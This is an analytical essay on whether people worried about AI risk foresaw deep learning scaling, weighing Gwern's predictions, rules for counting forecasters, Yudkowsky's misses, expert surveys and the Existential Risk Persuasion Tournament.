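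The formula also allows the loss to fall towards zero, although nobody can predict every word that someone else will write. Newer formulas include a minimum loss. OpenAI used such a formula for GPT-4, and *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* by Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) gives another. If the minimum for GPT-3's text is above 0.86, neither people nor models can reach that loss, and the guess about human performance is wrong. If the minimum is only slightly below 0.86, a model would need far more than 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach it.

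Compute did not grow as fast as the calculation assumed. The target is about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, but in November 2026 Vegesna and colleagues could only extrapolate to a budget of 10²⁹, about a seventh as much. AI systems still became far more capable than GPT-3, partly because companies changed their methods. For example, Gwern says in a later note to the Patel interview that laboratories had begun serious reinforcement learning on top of large pretrained models.

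If human-level AI does arrive in about 2027, the date in the footnote will have been right, but its account of how AI would reach that level will have been wrong. As with Moravec's forecast, even a large error in the compute estimate would have changed the date little, since needing a thousand times more compute would have delayed it by less than three years.

### The predictions of 2022

In the follow-up essay, Gwern made a longer list of predictions, mostly for the next two years. In 2025, Gwern added verdicts on some of them. Gwern also links to someone else's evaluation from October 2024, which is a useful check on Gwern's own verdicts.

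| Prediction in May 2022 | Result |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong, by Gwern's own verdict |
| No later model that uses all its parameters for every token will be larger than Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion | Apparently right, though companies often keep sizes secret |
| Someone will eventually make an AI that generates music | Right: Suno and Udio did |
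| Deep learning will start to replace older methods for analysing tables of data | Largely right, by Gwern's own verdict |
| The largest image models will stop falling for deliberately misleading pictures | Not yet proven, by Gwern's own verdict |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Wrong: Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| Automated theorem proving may be about to improve suddenly | Right: AI systems now settle long-open problems |

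Gwern calls the prediction about publicity the most important mistake, but doesn't feel bad about it. ChatGPT was only a somewhat better model with a more convenient interface, and nobody at OpenAI expected it to become so popular or to frighten its rivals into releasing their own models. This is a fair excuse for not predicting ChatGPT's success, but a weaker one for being sure that the large companies would hold back, especially as Gwern had asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively.

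The list is respectable overall, and most of its predictions were far from obvious in 2022. But Gwern gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether the confident predictions came true more often than the tentative ones. The 2025 verdicts also don't cover some of the predictions, including the one about self-driving cars.

### Forecaster or commentator

Patel's introduction of Gwern as "one of the first people to see LLM [large language model] scaling coming" is too generous for the years before GPT-3. OpenAI had already bet on scaling, and Kaplan and colleagues had already published their scaling formula, while Gwern still suspected that the gains from scale were slowing.

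Gwern has a stronger claim to having predicted the progress after GPT-3. A stock analyst who dismisses a company for years, then recommends its shares after reading an excellent annual report, while most other analysts are still laughing at them, deserves credit for the later gains but not the earlier ones. Gwern was in much the same position in 2020, when many readers were scoffing at GPT-3. Gwern's claim that much larger models would be much better was a real forecast, even though it relied on other people's graphs.

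Gwern had an advantage over OpenAI as a forecaster because someone living on less than $12,000 a year could not help the prediction come true by paying for a larger model. That makes Gwern's judgement easier to separate from the outcome. Gwern may still have affected the outcome, since Patel thinks Gwern deeply influenced the people building AGI.

Gwern mainly contributed by reading widely and noticing what mattered. Gwern told Patel that most people who wrote about AI had overlooked results such as Baidu's 2017 study. In Gwern's account, they had also believed the tidy stories in research papers, which attribute results to deep insight and leave out the trial and error that only plentiful compute makes possible. Drawing attention to neglected evidence is valuable, but it is mostly a commentator's skill, and the people who ran the experiments took more risk and deserve more credit.

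Gwern found Legg's blog through an interest in AI risk, and the blog contained an early, precise version of the case for scaling. But Gwern read Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg and remained sceptical of the case until machine learning researchers produced results that supported it.

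## How each membership rule changes the count

In the essay, Gwern credits Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei with foreseeing the deep learning boom. Gwern also has a reputation for foresight, which brings the total to six. The simplest tally weights all six equally and counts how many worried about AI. This is generous, because they foresaw different things, and in 2010 Amodei and Gwern weren't yet believers. But the claim that AI risk thinkers saw deep learning coming rests on something like this tally.

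### Six forecasters under six rules

The table shows whether each person met each membership rule at the date of the work that earned them credit. A question mark means the evidence is thin. If there is no evidence at all, the entry is "No?", because a claim of membership needs some support. The scores list the AI risk side first and everyone else second.

| Forecaster and work | Belief | Publication | Strict affiliation | Self-description | Recognition | Origin |
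|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, hardware forecast, 1998 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Schmidhuber, image contests, 2011 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Legg, AGI forecast, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No? | No? | No? | No |
| Sutskever, AlexNet, 2012 | No? | No | No | No? | No? | No |
| Amodei, scaling laws, 2020 | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No |
| Gwern, scaling essay, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No? |
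| Score on the likelier answers | 3–3 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1–5 | 2–4 | 0–6 |
| Lowest and highest score for the risk side | 2–4, 4–2 | 2–4, 3–3 | 1–5, 3–3 | 0–6, 4–2 | 0–6, 4–2 | 0–6, 1–5 |

Most of the doubtful entries are for Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. Legg was more a friendly critic of the Singularity Institute than a member of its circle. There is no evidence of what Sutskever thought about AI risk in 2012, and Amodei had not clearly warned of a catastrophe in public by 2020. Gwern's origin entry has a question mark because Gwern found Legg's blog through an interest in AI risk but was persuaded by experimental results.

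With the likelier answers, the risk side gets at most half the points under any rule. It can lead 4–2 only under rules about private belief, self-description or reputation, and only if every doubtful entry is decided in its favor.

The count also depends on which achievement earns Sutskever his point. He had given a short public warning by the time of GPT-3, so if he gets his point for that instead of AlexNet, the more likely score becomes 4–2 under the belief rule and 3–3 under the publication rule. A good reason to prefer GPT-3 as the test of foresight is that most of its improvement came from scale alone. A reason to prefer AlexNet is that by 2020 Sutskever was extending a success he already had.

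Moravec and Schmidhuber stay on the other side under every rule, so the dispute is about the remaining four people. Each person who changes sides changes the gap by two. The risk side leads only if all four count as AI risk thinkers, which makes the count 4–2. If three count, the sides tie 3–3, and if none count, the risk side trails 0–6.

Sorting the six by their present opinions gives 4–2, because four of them have now warned about AI in public. Someone who sorts this way won't notice that the classification is open to dispute. The publication rule gives 2–4 only because it has a date cutoff.

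The count also depends on who is on the list. Gwern writes that in 2010 everyone who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted in a moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding DeepMind. His five names are only part of that group. They don't include Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who had worked on neural networks while the field was unfashionable and had not warned of an AI catastrophe by 2010. Adding these three to the other side changes the risk side's best score from 4–2 to 4–5 and its worst from 0–6 to 0–9. Gwern was giving examples and had no reason to make the list complete, so the count can't show how the whole group divided.

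### Counting people twice, and counting AGI builders

If each of the six can count on only one side, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei must be either AI risk thinkers or researchers, although a person can easily be both. If people can count on both sides, machine learning and robotics researchers always get five points, for Moravec, Schmidhuber, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei, because Gwern has never been a professional researcher. AI risk thinkers get zero to four points, depending on the rule, so the score ranges from 0–5 to 4–5. A dated publication rule gives 2–5.

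If people can belong to both groups, the boundary between the groups matters less. Classifying Amodei as an AI risk thinker in 2020 no longer takes a point from the researchers, so it changes the gap by one point instead of two. But if all four disputed people count as AI risk thinkers, the six people produce nine points. Splitting each shared point in half keeps the total at six. AI risk thinkers then get one point for Gwern and half a point for each of the other three, which gives them 2½ points to the researchers' 3½.

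Adding a separate group for AGI builders changes the count more. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei all set out to build AGI, so putting them in that group leaves one AI risk thinker, three AGI builders and two other researchers. But Sutskever was still a student when he built AlexNet, a network that labels photographs. If the rule classifies people by what they were doing at the time of the work, he joins the other researchers, and the count becomes one AI risk thinker, two AGI builders and three other researchers.

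Moravec and Schmidhuber could also count as AGI builders, since Moravec wanted to build robots with human abilities and Schmidhuber's group worked on theoretical methods for solving every kind of problem. If they do, all five people on Gwern's list are AGI builders and none are ordinary researchers. This may be the most accurate description of who believed in deep learning early, though AGI builders are a self-selected group.

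### Why the total number of people matters

A group's number of successes means little without its size. As an invented example, suppose there were 40 AI risk writers and 10,000 machine learning researchers in 2010, and that four of the writers and 20 of the researchers foresaw deep learning. The researchers have five times as many successes, but the risk writers' success rate is 50 times as high (10% versus 0.2%). Now suppose the four successful risk writers were also researchers, and we reclassify them as researchers one at a time.

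| Disputed people still counted as risk writers | Risk writers who were right | Researchers who were right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.20%) |
| 3 | 3 of 39 (7.7%) | 21 of 10,001 (0.21%) |
| 2 | 2 of 38 (5.3%) | 22 of 10,002 (0.22%) |
| 1 | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 23 of 10,003 (0.23%) |
| 0 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 24 of 10,004 (0.24%) |

Moving the four disputed people from the risk writers to the researchers cuts the risk writers' rate from 50 times the researchers' rate to zero, because those four are all of the risk writers' successes. The researchers are a much larger group, so their rate hardly changes. If the risk writers had 400 successes among 4,000 people, moving four of the successes would lower their rate only from 10% to 9.9%, and the argument about Amodei's housemates would hardly affect the result.

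With groups this small, luck could greatly affect the results. With 4 successes among 40 people, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 24%. Moving all four people out of the group would leave no successes among 36, but the underlying rate could still be 8%, since a group with that rate would produce no successes about one time in twenty. That would be more than thirty times the researchers' rate. Moving the four would therefore remove the evidence that risk writers were good forecasters without showing that they were bad ones.

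Changing the size of either group can matter as much as moving people between them. If everyone who commented on a forum about AI risk counts as a risk writer, the group grows from 40 to 400, and its four successes make a rate of 1%. Most of the 10,000 researchers in the example had never worked on neural networks. If the comparison is with 200 who had, and all 20 successes came from them, their rate is 10%, the same as the risk writers' original rate.

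The count of people who were right and the count of everyone in the group have to use the same membership rule. A rule loose enough to include Legg because he spoke at the Singularity Summit also adds every other speaker to the total, while a strict rule that keeps the group small may exclude him.

Silence also counts as a mistake in these rates. Most researchers in 2010 never wrote down what they expected from neural networks, and someone who studied a narrow problem in statistics had no particular duty to. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 had published a view and 20 of them were right. Their success rate would be 20%, twice the risk writers' rate if all 40 risk writers had published a view. Leaving out silent people favors a field where only the confident speak up, but a small group that likes making predictions benefits if they are included. I would rather leave them out when the purpose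 is to choose whom to listen to, since that choice is limited to people who speak.

### Yudkowsky's misses

A tally of successes also leaves out failed forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's matter most, because he founded the Singularity Institute and counts as an AI risk thinker under every rule in the table.

In 2008 he wrote a blog post mocking people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea. He pointed out that they had been promoting it for thirty years without producing real AI. He also rejected the argument that a network should become intelligent because it resembles a brain, saying the resemblance was superficial. In the comments he added that he was "no fan of neurons".

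His defenders say he was attacking bad arguments and marketing, and never claimed that neural networks could not work. That is a fair reading of parts of the post, but someone who expected neural networks to dominate the field within a few years is unlikely to have written it that way.

Yudkowsky was wrong about how soon neural networks would succeed, but he also raised a separate problem with them that researchers still haven't solved. In a paper published the same year, he wrote that users could not see how neural networks reached decisions, and that this made them unsuitable for building an AI that had to be reliably safe. He feared that the field would end up with powerful, mature methods that nobody could make safe without starting again.

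In late 2021, after GPT-3, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered that none came to mind and that his view of the future didn't generally supply such predictions. He credited Amodei with "something like an advance prediction" of GPT-3, but still doubted that anyone could reach human-level performance just by enlarging the GPT design to 300 trillion parameters and training it on ten trillion samples.

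Yudkowsky, the best-known AI risk thinker, claimed no credit for foreseeing language models and gave it to Amodei, whose membership is in dispute. If Amodei is excluded, the community can claim only Legg, who was barely a member, and Gwern, who came to believe in scaling late.

### Garfinkel's review and the replies

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel compiled the fullest list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other intelligent people who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still took AI risk seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

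Two of his examples are clear failures. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected revolutionary nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute started designing a programming language called Flare for the job. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.

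Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson also bears directly on scaling. He described a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and writes an AI able to improve its own code. The AI then quickly becomes enormously powerful without much compute. Two of his reasons were that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long, and that a fairly small change in brain design seemed to separate people from chimpanzees.

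Hanson, who was sceptical of Yudkowsky's warnings, put more weight than Yudkowsky did on compute and accumulated knowledge, and Garfinkel judges that this fits the following decade better. The genome argument shows why, because a short program can still need a huge amount of calculation to learn anything, as GPT-3 did. But neither man foresaw deep learning. Hanson praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

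Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked. In a later comment, he explained that he had chosen the first ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and that a fuller search would probably have turned up better predictions. He conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, but stood by the narrower claim that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts.

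Neither Garfinkel's list nor Gwern's can provide a success rate, because Gwern collected people who had turned out to be right and Garfinkel collected occasions on which one person had turned out to be wrong. But Garfinkel's examples show that a tally with no misses on the AI risk side is incomplete.

Richard Ngo, whose claim about forecasters began this dispute, was among the critics. He replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinkers, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He also worried that Garfinkel's method would favour people who say little or merely repeat the average opinion. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his ideas very seriously.

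Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, answered that the numbers matter to anyone making decisions now. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone, money spent on preventing pandemics achieves very little, because the people it saves would almost certainly die anyway. If the chance is below 50%, that work keeps most of its value.

Ngo is right that a person can be a valuable thinker and a poor forecaster, but the tally is about forecasts. His argument also applies to both sides. If originality tends to bring a mixed record, that also holds for neural network researchers in the 1980s and 1990s, who did groundbreaking work and made many promises that came to nothing.

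Garfinkel also points out that one way to be early is to be too confident. A person who believes things before the evidence is in will sometimes be years ahead of everyone else and sometimes badly wrong, and a list of successes shows only the times they were ahead. Sutskever may have felt much the same certainty about large networks as Yudkowsky felt about his own team.

### A failed prediction on LessWrong

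The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* is a more recent miss. Its author wrote most of it in July 2021, a year after GPT-3, and posted it that November. The post divides the case for reaching AGI with language models into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
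3. A model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

The author accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. If the important abilities appear only with the last small reduction in loss, a company might need an impractical amount of compute to reach them.

The main evidence was a comparison with BERT-Large, an earlier language model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most tasks, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large with extra training on the task. Either prompting failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the increase in size had added little intelligence. The author thought researchers couldn't tell which, and concluded that larger models would mostly make existing abilities more reliable.

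This was a careful argument about measurement, and much better than scoffing at GPT-3, but the forecast was wrong. The author expected little to come of the models' abstract reasoning, and AI systems built on language models now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades. Companies achieved this partly with new training methods, so the result doesn't show that step four was true for scale alone. By the time the post appeared, the author no longer fully endorsed some of its claims, and warned readers of this.

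The membership rule determines whether the miss counts against the AI risk side, just as it determines whether the successes count for that side. The author posted on LessWrong, which is enough under a loose affiliation rule. But in the post, the author disagrees with people there who worried that a GPT-like model might become the first superhuman AGI. Under a publication rule, the post is no evidence that the author was an AI risk thinker. Anyone who credits Gwern's successes to the AI risk side because he belonged to LessWrong should count this miss against it too.

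### The interviews of 2011

A fairer comparison starts with people chosen before anyone knew who was right. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) summarises interviews with one of the few such groups from before AlexNet. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in fields related to AI. He asked by what year they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe intervened.

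Twenty of them gave all three dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Legg's answers to a similar question in June 2011 were earlier than the panel's, at 2018, 2028 and 2050. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, gave much later dates of 2050, 2062 and 2112.

Nobody can score these answers precisely, because people still disagree about whether AI has reached the target. But the question allowed a machine to be better at some of the four subjects than others, and AI in 2026 is already extremely strong in mathematics and programming. Littman's dates look much too late. The panel's median may turn out to be several years late, and Legg's may be close.

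AGI researchers were overrepresented on the panel. Of the 27 participants AI Impacts classifies, including some who gave less complete answers, it counts 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. AGI researchers were a tiny part of the field in 2011, so they had far more influence on the median than they would have in a random sample.

Most participants also seem to have thought it implausible that AI would cause human extinction. Kruel asked how likely extinction was if people built a self-modifying AI without proving it safe. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous. Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, and Paul Cohen said near zero. Michael Dyer was a partial exception, because he was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought their survival would depend on whether the robots chose to keep some of them.

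A group largely unworried about extinction therefore had a median date only seven years later than Legg's. This is some evidence against the view that worrying about AI was what let people see it coming. But the question was about dates, not neural networks or scale, so the answers don't show how many panel members expected deep learning to succeed.

### The expert survey of 2016

The 2016 survey gives a much better view of ordinary researchers. Its 352 respondents, about 21% of those invited, had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. They were not chosen for their forecasts or opinions about risk. But the survey came four years after AlexNet, so it can test only whether they foresaw what happened after 2016.

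Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers on 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program. He judged that 10 had happened, compared with the roughly nine implied by the experts' probabilities. He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The experts scored 0.19, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, where lower is better.

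Levermore also tested different timing. If the experts had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast, their score would have risen to about 0.27, so they had the overall pace about right.

The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21, almost as good as the experts' score. AI moved faster than the experts expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Language models accounted for much of the unexpectedly fast progress, so the survey was weakest at predicting what believers in scaling claim to have foreseen.

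A repeat of the survey suggests the good result was partly luck. In summer 2022 the organisers put the same questions to 740 researchers chosen in the same way. Asterisk reports that nine milestones came sooner than this group expected and none came later. The researchers thought eight of the nine had less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. The median respondent expected a program to beat leading poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

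Answers also changed with the wording. In 2016, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061, but when the survey asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the median was 2138. Asterisk suggests that many researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable and gave similar numbers whenever anyone asked, so their forecasts could turn out to be right by luck.

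The longest-range forecasts have been the least accurate. The median respondent in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066. In October 2026, forty years early, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. A writer can make mainstream researchers look accurate by citing the 2016 milestones up to 2023, or inaccurate by citing the 2022 survey or the mathematics forecast. The choice of forecasts changes mainstream researchers' record as much as moving Legg or Amodei between groups changes the AI risk thinkers' record.

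### The forecasts for 2025

Most respondents to a later survey, which asked for predictions about 2025, were worried about AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with two partner organisations. The 421 respondents came mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of one partner, the AI Digest. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

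| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
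| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents predicted most of the test results well. Their FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive, because the best score was 2% when the survey opened, though it jumped to 24% before the survey closed. They were less accurate about the wider world. AI companies earned almost twice as much as the respondents predicted, and the public worried about technology less than a third as much as predicted. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did.

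Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions Matthews praises, finished third and fourteenth out of 421 entrants. Both results are excellent, but some entrants will finish near the top of any contest, so the median is better evidence of how well the group understood AI.

The survey has no comparable panel of unworried researchers, so it can't show that worry helped. Among the respondents, who followed AI closely, Epoch AI did compare those who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 with those who expected it later. Their one-year forecasts were about equally accurate, with a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for the group that expected it later. Comparing the worried with the unworried requires a contest that asks both groups the same questions, such as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

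## Whether foresight about scaling supports warnings about risk

Even if every successful forecaster had been an AI risk thinker, that alone would not show that AI is dangerous. Getting from good forecasts to credible warnings takes an argument with several steps:

1. AI risk thinkers foresaw scaling.
2. They foresaw it because they understood AI better than most experts did.
3. The same understanding lies behind their warnings.
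4. Their warnings therefore deserve more trust.

The conclusion is less certain than any single step. If each of the first three claims has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34% (0.7³).

### Whether they foresaw it

The best defence of the claim about foresight is that the circle of people who worried about AI was a good place to look for the right idea, even if only a few of them held it. This defence doesn't depend on who wins the tally. People in that circle discussed human-level AI constantly, while most researchers avoided the subject. In 2009, someone who wanted to hear a reasoned case for human-level AI in the 2020s had a better chance of finding it on Shane Legg's blog than at an ordinary machine learning conference.

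But the same reader would also have found Goertzel's hopes for 2016 and Yudkowsky's talk of a small team in a basement, and had no reliable way to tell whom to believe. Gwern read Legg's blog at the time and remained sceptical. The evidence supports the modest claim that people in and around this circle took rapid progress seriously and a few of them forecast it well.

### Where the successful forecasts came from

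Worrying about AI could plausibly make someone better at forecasting it, because they may follow long-range trends that specialists have no professional reason to track. A researcher can do good work on labeling photographs without asking what neural networks will be able to do in twenty years, but someone who fears that AI might kill everyone has to ask, because the danger depends on the answer.

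The four disputed people, however, reached their views differently. Growth in compute persuaded Legg, and the behaviour of neural networks persuaded Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern.

Gwern credits Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber with the same foresight, yet neither was alarmed. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described an attractive future in which intelligent machines, the offspring of human minds, take over from biological people. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out once people had nothing left to contribute. In a 1998 paper on computer hardware, he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. The flood had already covered arithmetic and record-keeping, and he cheerfully proposed building arks because he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

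Schmidhuber expects machines to leave people behind too. In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, he said that they would give people about as much attention as people give ants. He thinks that intelligent beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, so very advanced AIs would mostly be interested in each other. He also expects them to move into space, because it has far more energy and material than Earth. His argument is not very reassuring, because people rarely hate ants but still pour concrete over anthills when they want a car park. Sutskever used almost the same comparison in 2019 to explain why AGI might be dangerous.

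Legg is a closer comparison, because Schmidhuber co-advised his doctoral thesis. Both knew the same theory of ideal agents and expected machines to overtake people, yet Legg called AI the century's greatest risk. His worry didn't come from understanding neural networks better than Schmidhuber did.

The two enthusiasts show that a person can foresee the rise of neural networks or cheap computing without being worried, though two cases can't prove that worry never improves a forecast. Yudkowsky, similarly, expected extremely powerful AI before he reached his present view of what it would do. He was trying to build superhuman AI in 2001. New Statesman (2025) describes how dramatically he has changed his mind since then, and he has now co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

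Moravec's and Schmidhuber's forecasts also support warnings about AI risk, though a tally of who gave warnings would not show this. Both men predicted that machines would end human dominance, and neither wanted to frighten people. Part of their disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about values. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children, so he could still consider a future that belonged to them a success. Someone who accepts his forecast but cares mainly about living people has reason to be alarmed.

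### From powerful AI to catastrophe

The chance of an AI catastrophe this century can be split into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if powerful AI arrives)

If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the risk is the chance that powerful AI is built multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Foresight about scaling bears mostly on the first number. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 50% and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 2%, for a total risk of 1%. If the success of scaling convinces the sceptic that powerful AI is certain, the total rises only to 2%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would also have to multiply the second estimate by ten, and a graph of falling prediction errors gives little reason to do that.

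Timing is one link between forecasts about scaling and warnings about risk. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2080, researchers have fifty fewer years to learn how to control it. Someone who was right about the pace of progress may therefore have been right about one source of danger. How much the lost time matters depends on how hard the control problem is and whether researchers can solve it before they have powerful systems to study.

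A stronger link between foresight about scaling and warnings about risk is that neural networks acquire abilities nobody programmed into them. GPT-3's developers did not program it to add numbers and had to test it to learn that it could. Someone who understood early that scaling would work this way could also see that companies might build systems whose abilities and goals they had not chosen and could not easily inspect. Amodei's worries fit this reasoning.

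Many of the best-known warnings about AI did not originate in predictions about scaling. Yudkowsky imagined a team in a basement building AI with little compute. The argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power doesn't depend on neural networks, and it would be no stronger or weaker if deep learning had failed. People who accept this argument therefore can't count the success of scaling as evidence for it.

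LeCun was also right about neural networks, but he disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about extinction risk. This suggests that being right about neural networks doesn't give someone special insight into that risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best available test of whether good forecasters worry more is a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. It had 169 forecasters, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary from the institute. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The experts typically worked on these threats in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

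Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated the questions in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and let them revise their answers again. The experts remained more worried than the superforecasters. According to the institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

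The sharpest disagreement about the long run was over AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

The experts and superforecasters roughly resemble the two groups in the dispute about foresight. According to the tournament's main report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attending a meetup is a very loose tie, and many of the experts knew more about viruses or missiles than about AI. Still, the experts were both more worried than the superforecasters and closer to the AI risk community.

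By mid-2025 the answers to 38 short-term questions were known. The institute published the forecasters' scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and explained them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

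| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

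Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did much better. The experts' probability for each result, divided by the superforecasters', gives a ratio, and the four ratios multiply to about 65. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models helped with all four tests, so the results were far from independent. Counted as a single observation, they are moderate evidence for the experts' view, favouring it by a factor of perhaps two to four.

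This is some of the best evidence for the people who worry about AI, since the more worried group was also less surprised by its progress. However, the experts also expected fast progress in other technologies, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI in those years.

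Across all the subjects, experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The second formula's success fits the history of scaling, in which extrapolating trends often worked better than expert intuition.

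The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individuals' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy measure covered questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so worry could still be related to skill at forecasting AI in particular. The results give no general reason to trust worried people more or less than others.

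### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

People who warn about AI can reply that these were the wrong questions. Predicting a score on a mathematics test three years ahead takes different skills from judging whether people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) made a similar point in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began. They wrote that forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Forecasts of human extinction are an extreme case because nobody would be left to score them if they came true.

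The reply is sound, but it also weakens the argument from scaling. Neither GPT-3's appearance nor a gold medal in mathematics tested whether AI can be controlled. Someone who considers success on 38 questions weak evidence about extinction can't consistently treat success on one question about neural networks as strong evidence.

Foreseeing scaling in 2009 meant disagreeing with most experts about something more than a decade away, which is closer to what a warning about extinction requires than a three-year forecast is. But the sample is small. The tournament had 169 participants and 38 answers, while the early history of scaling has a handful of people and one very large event.

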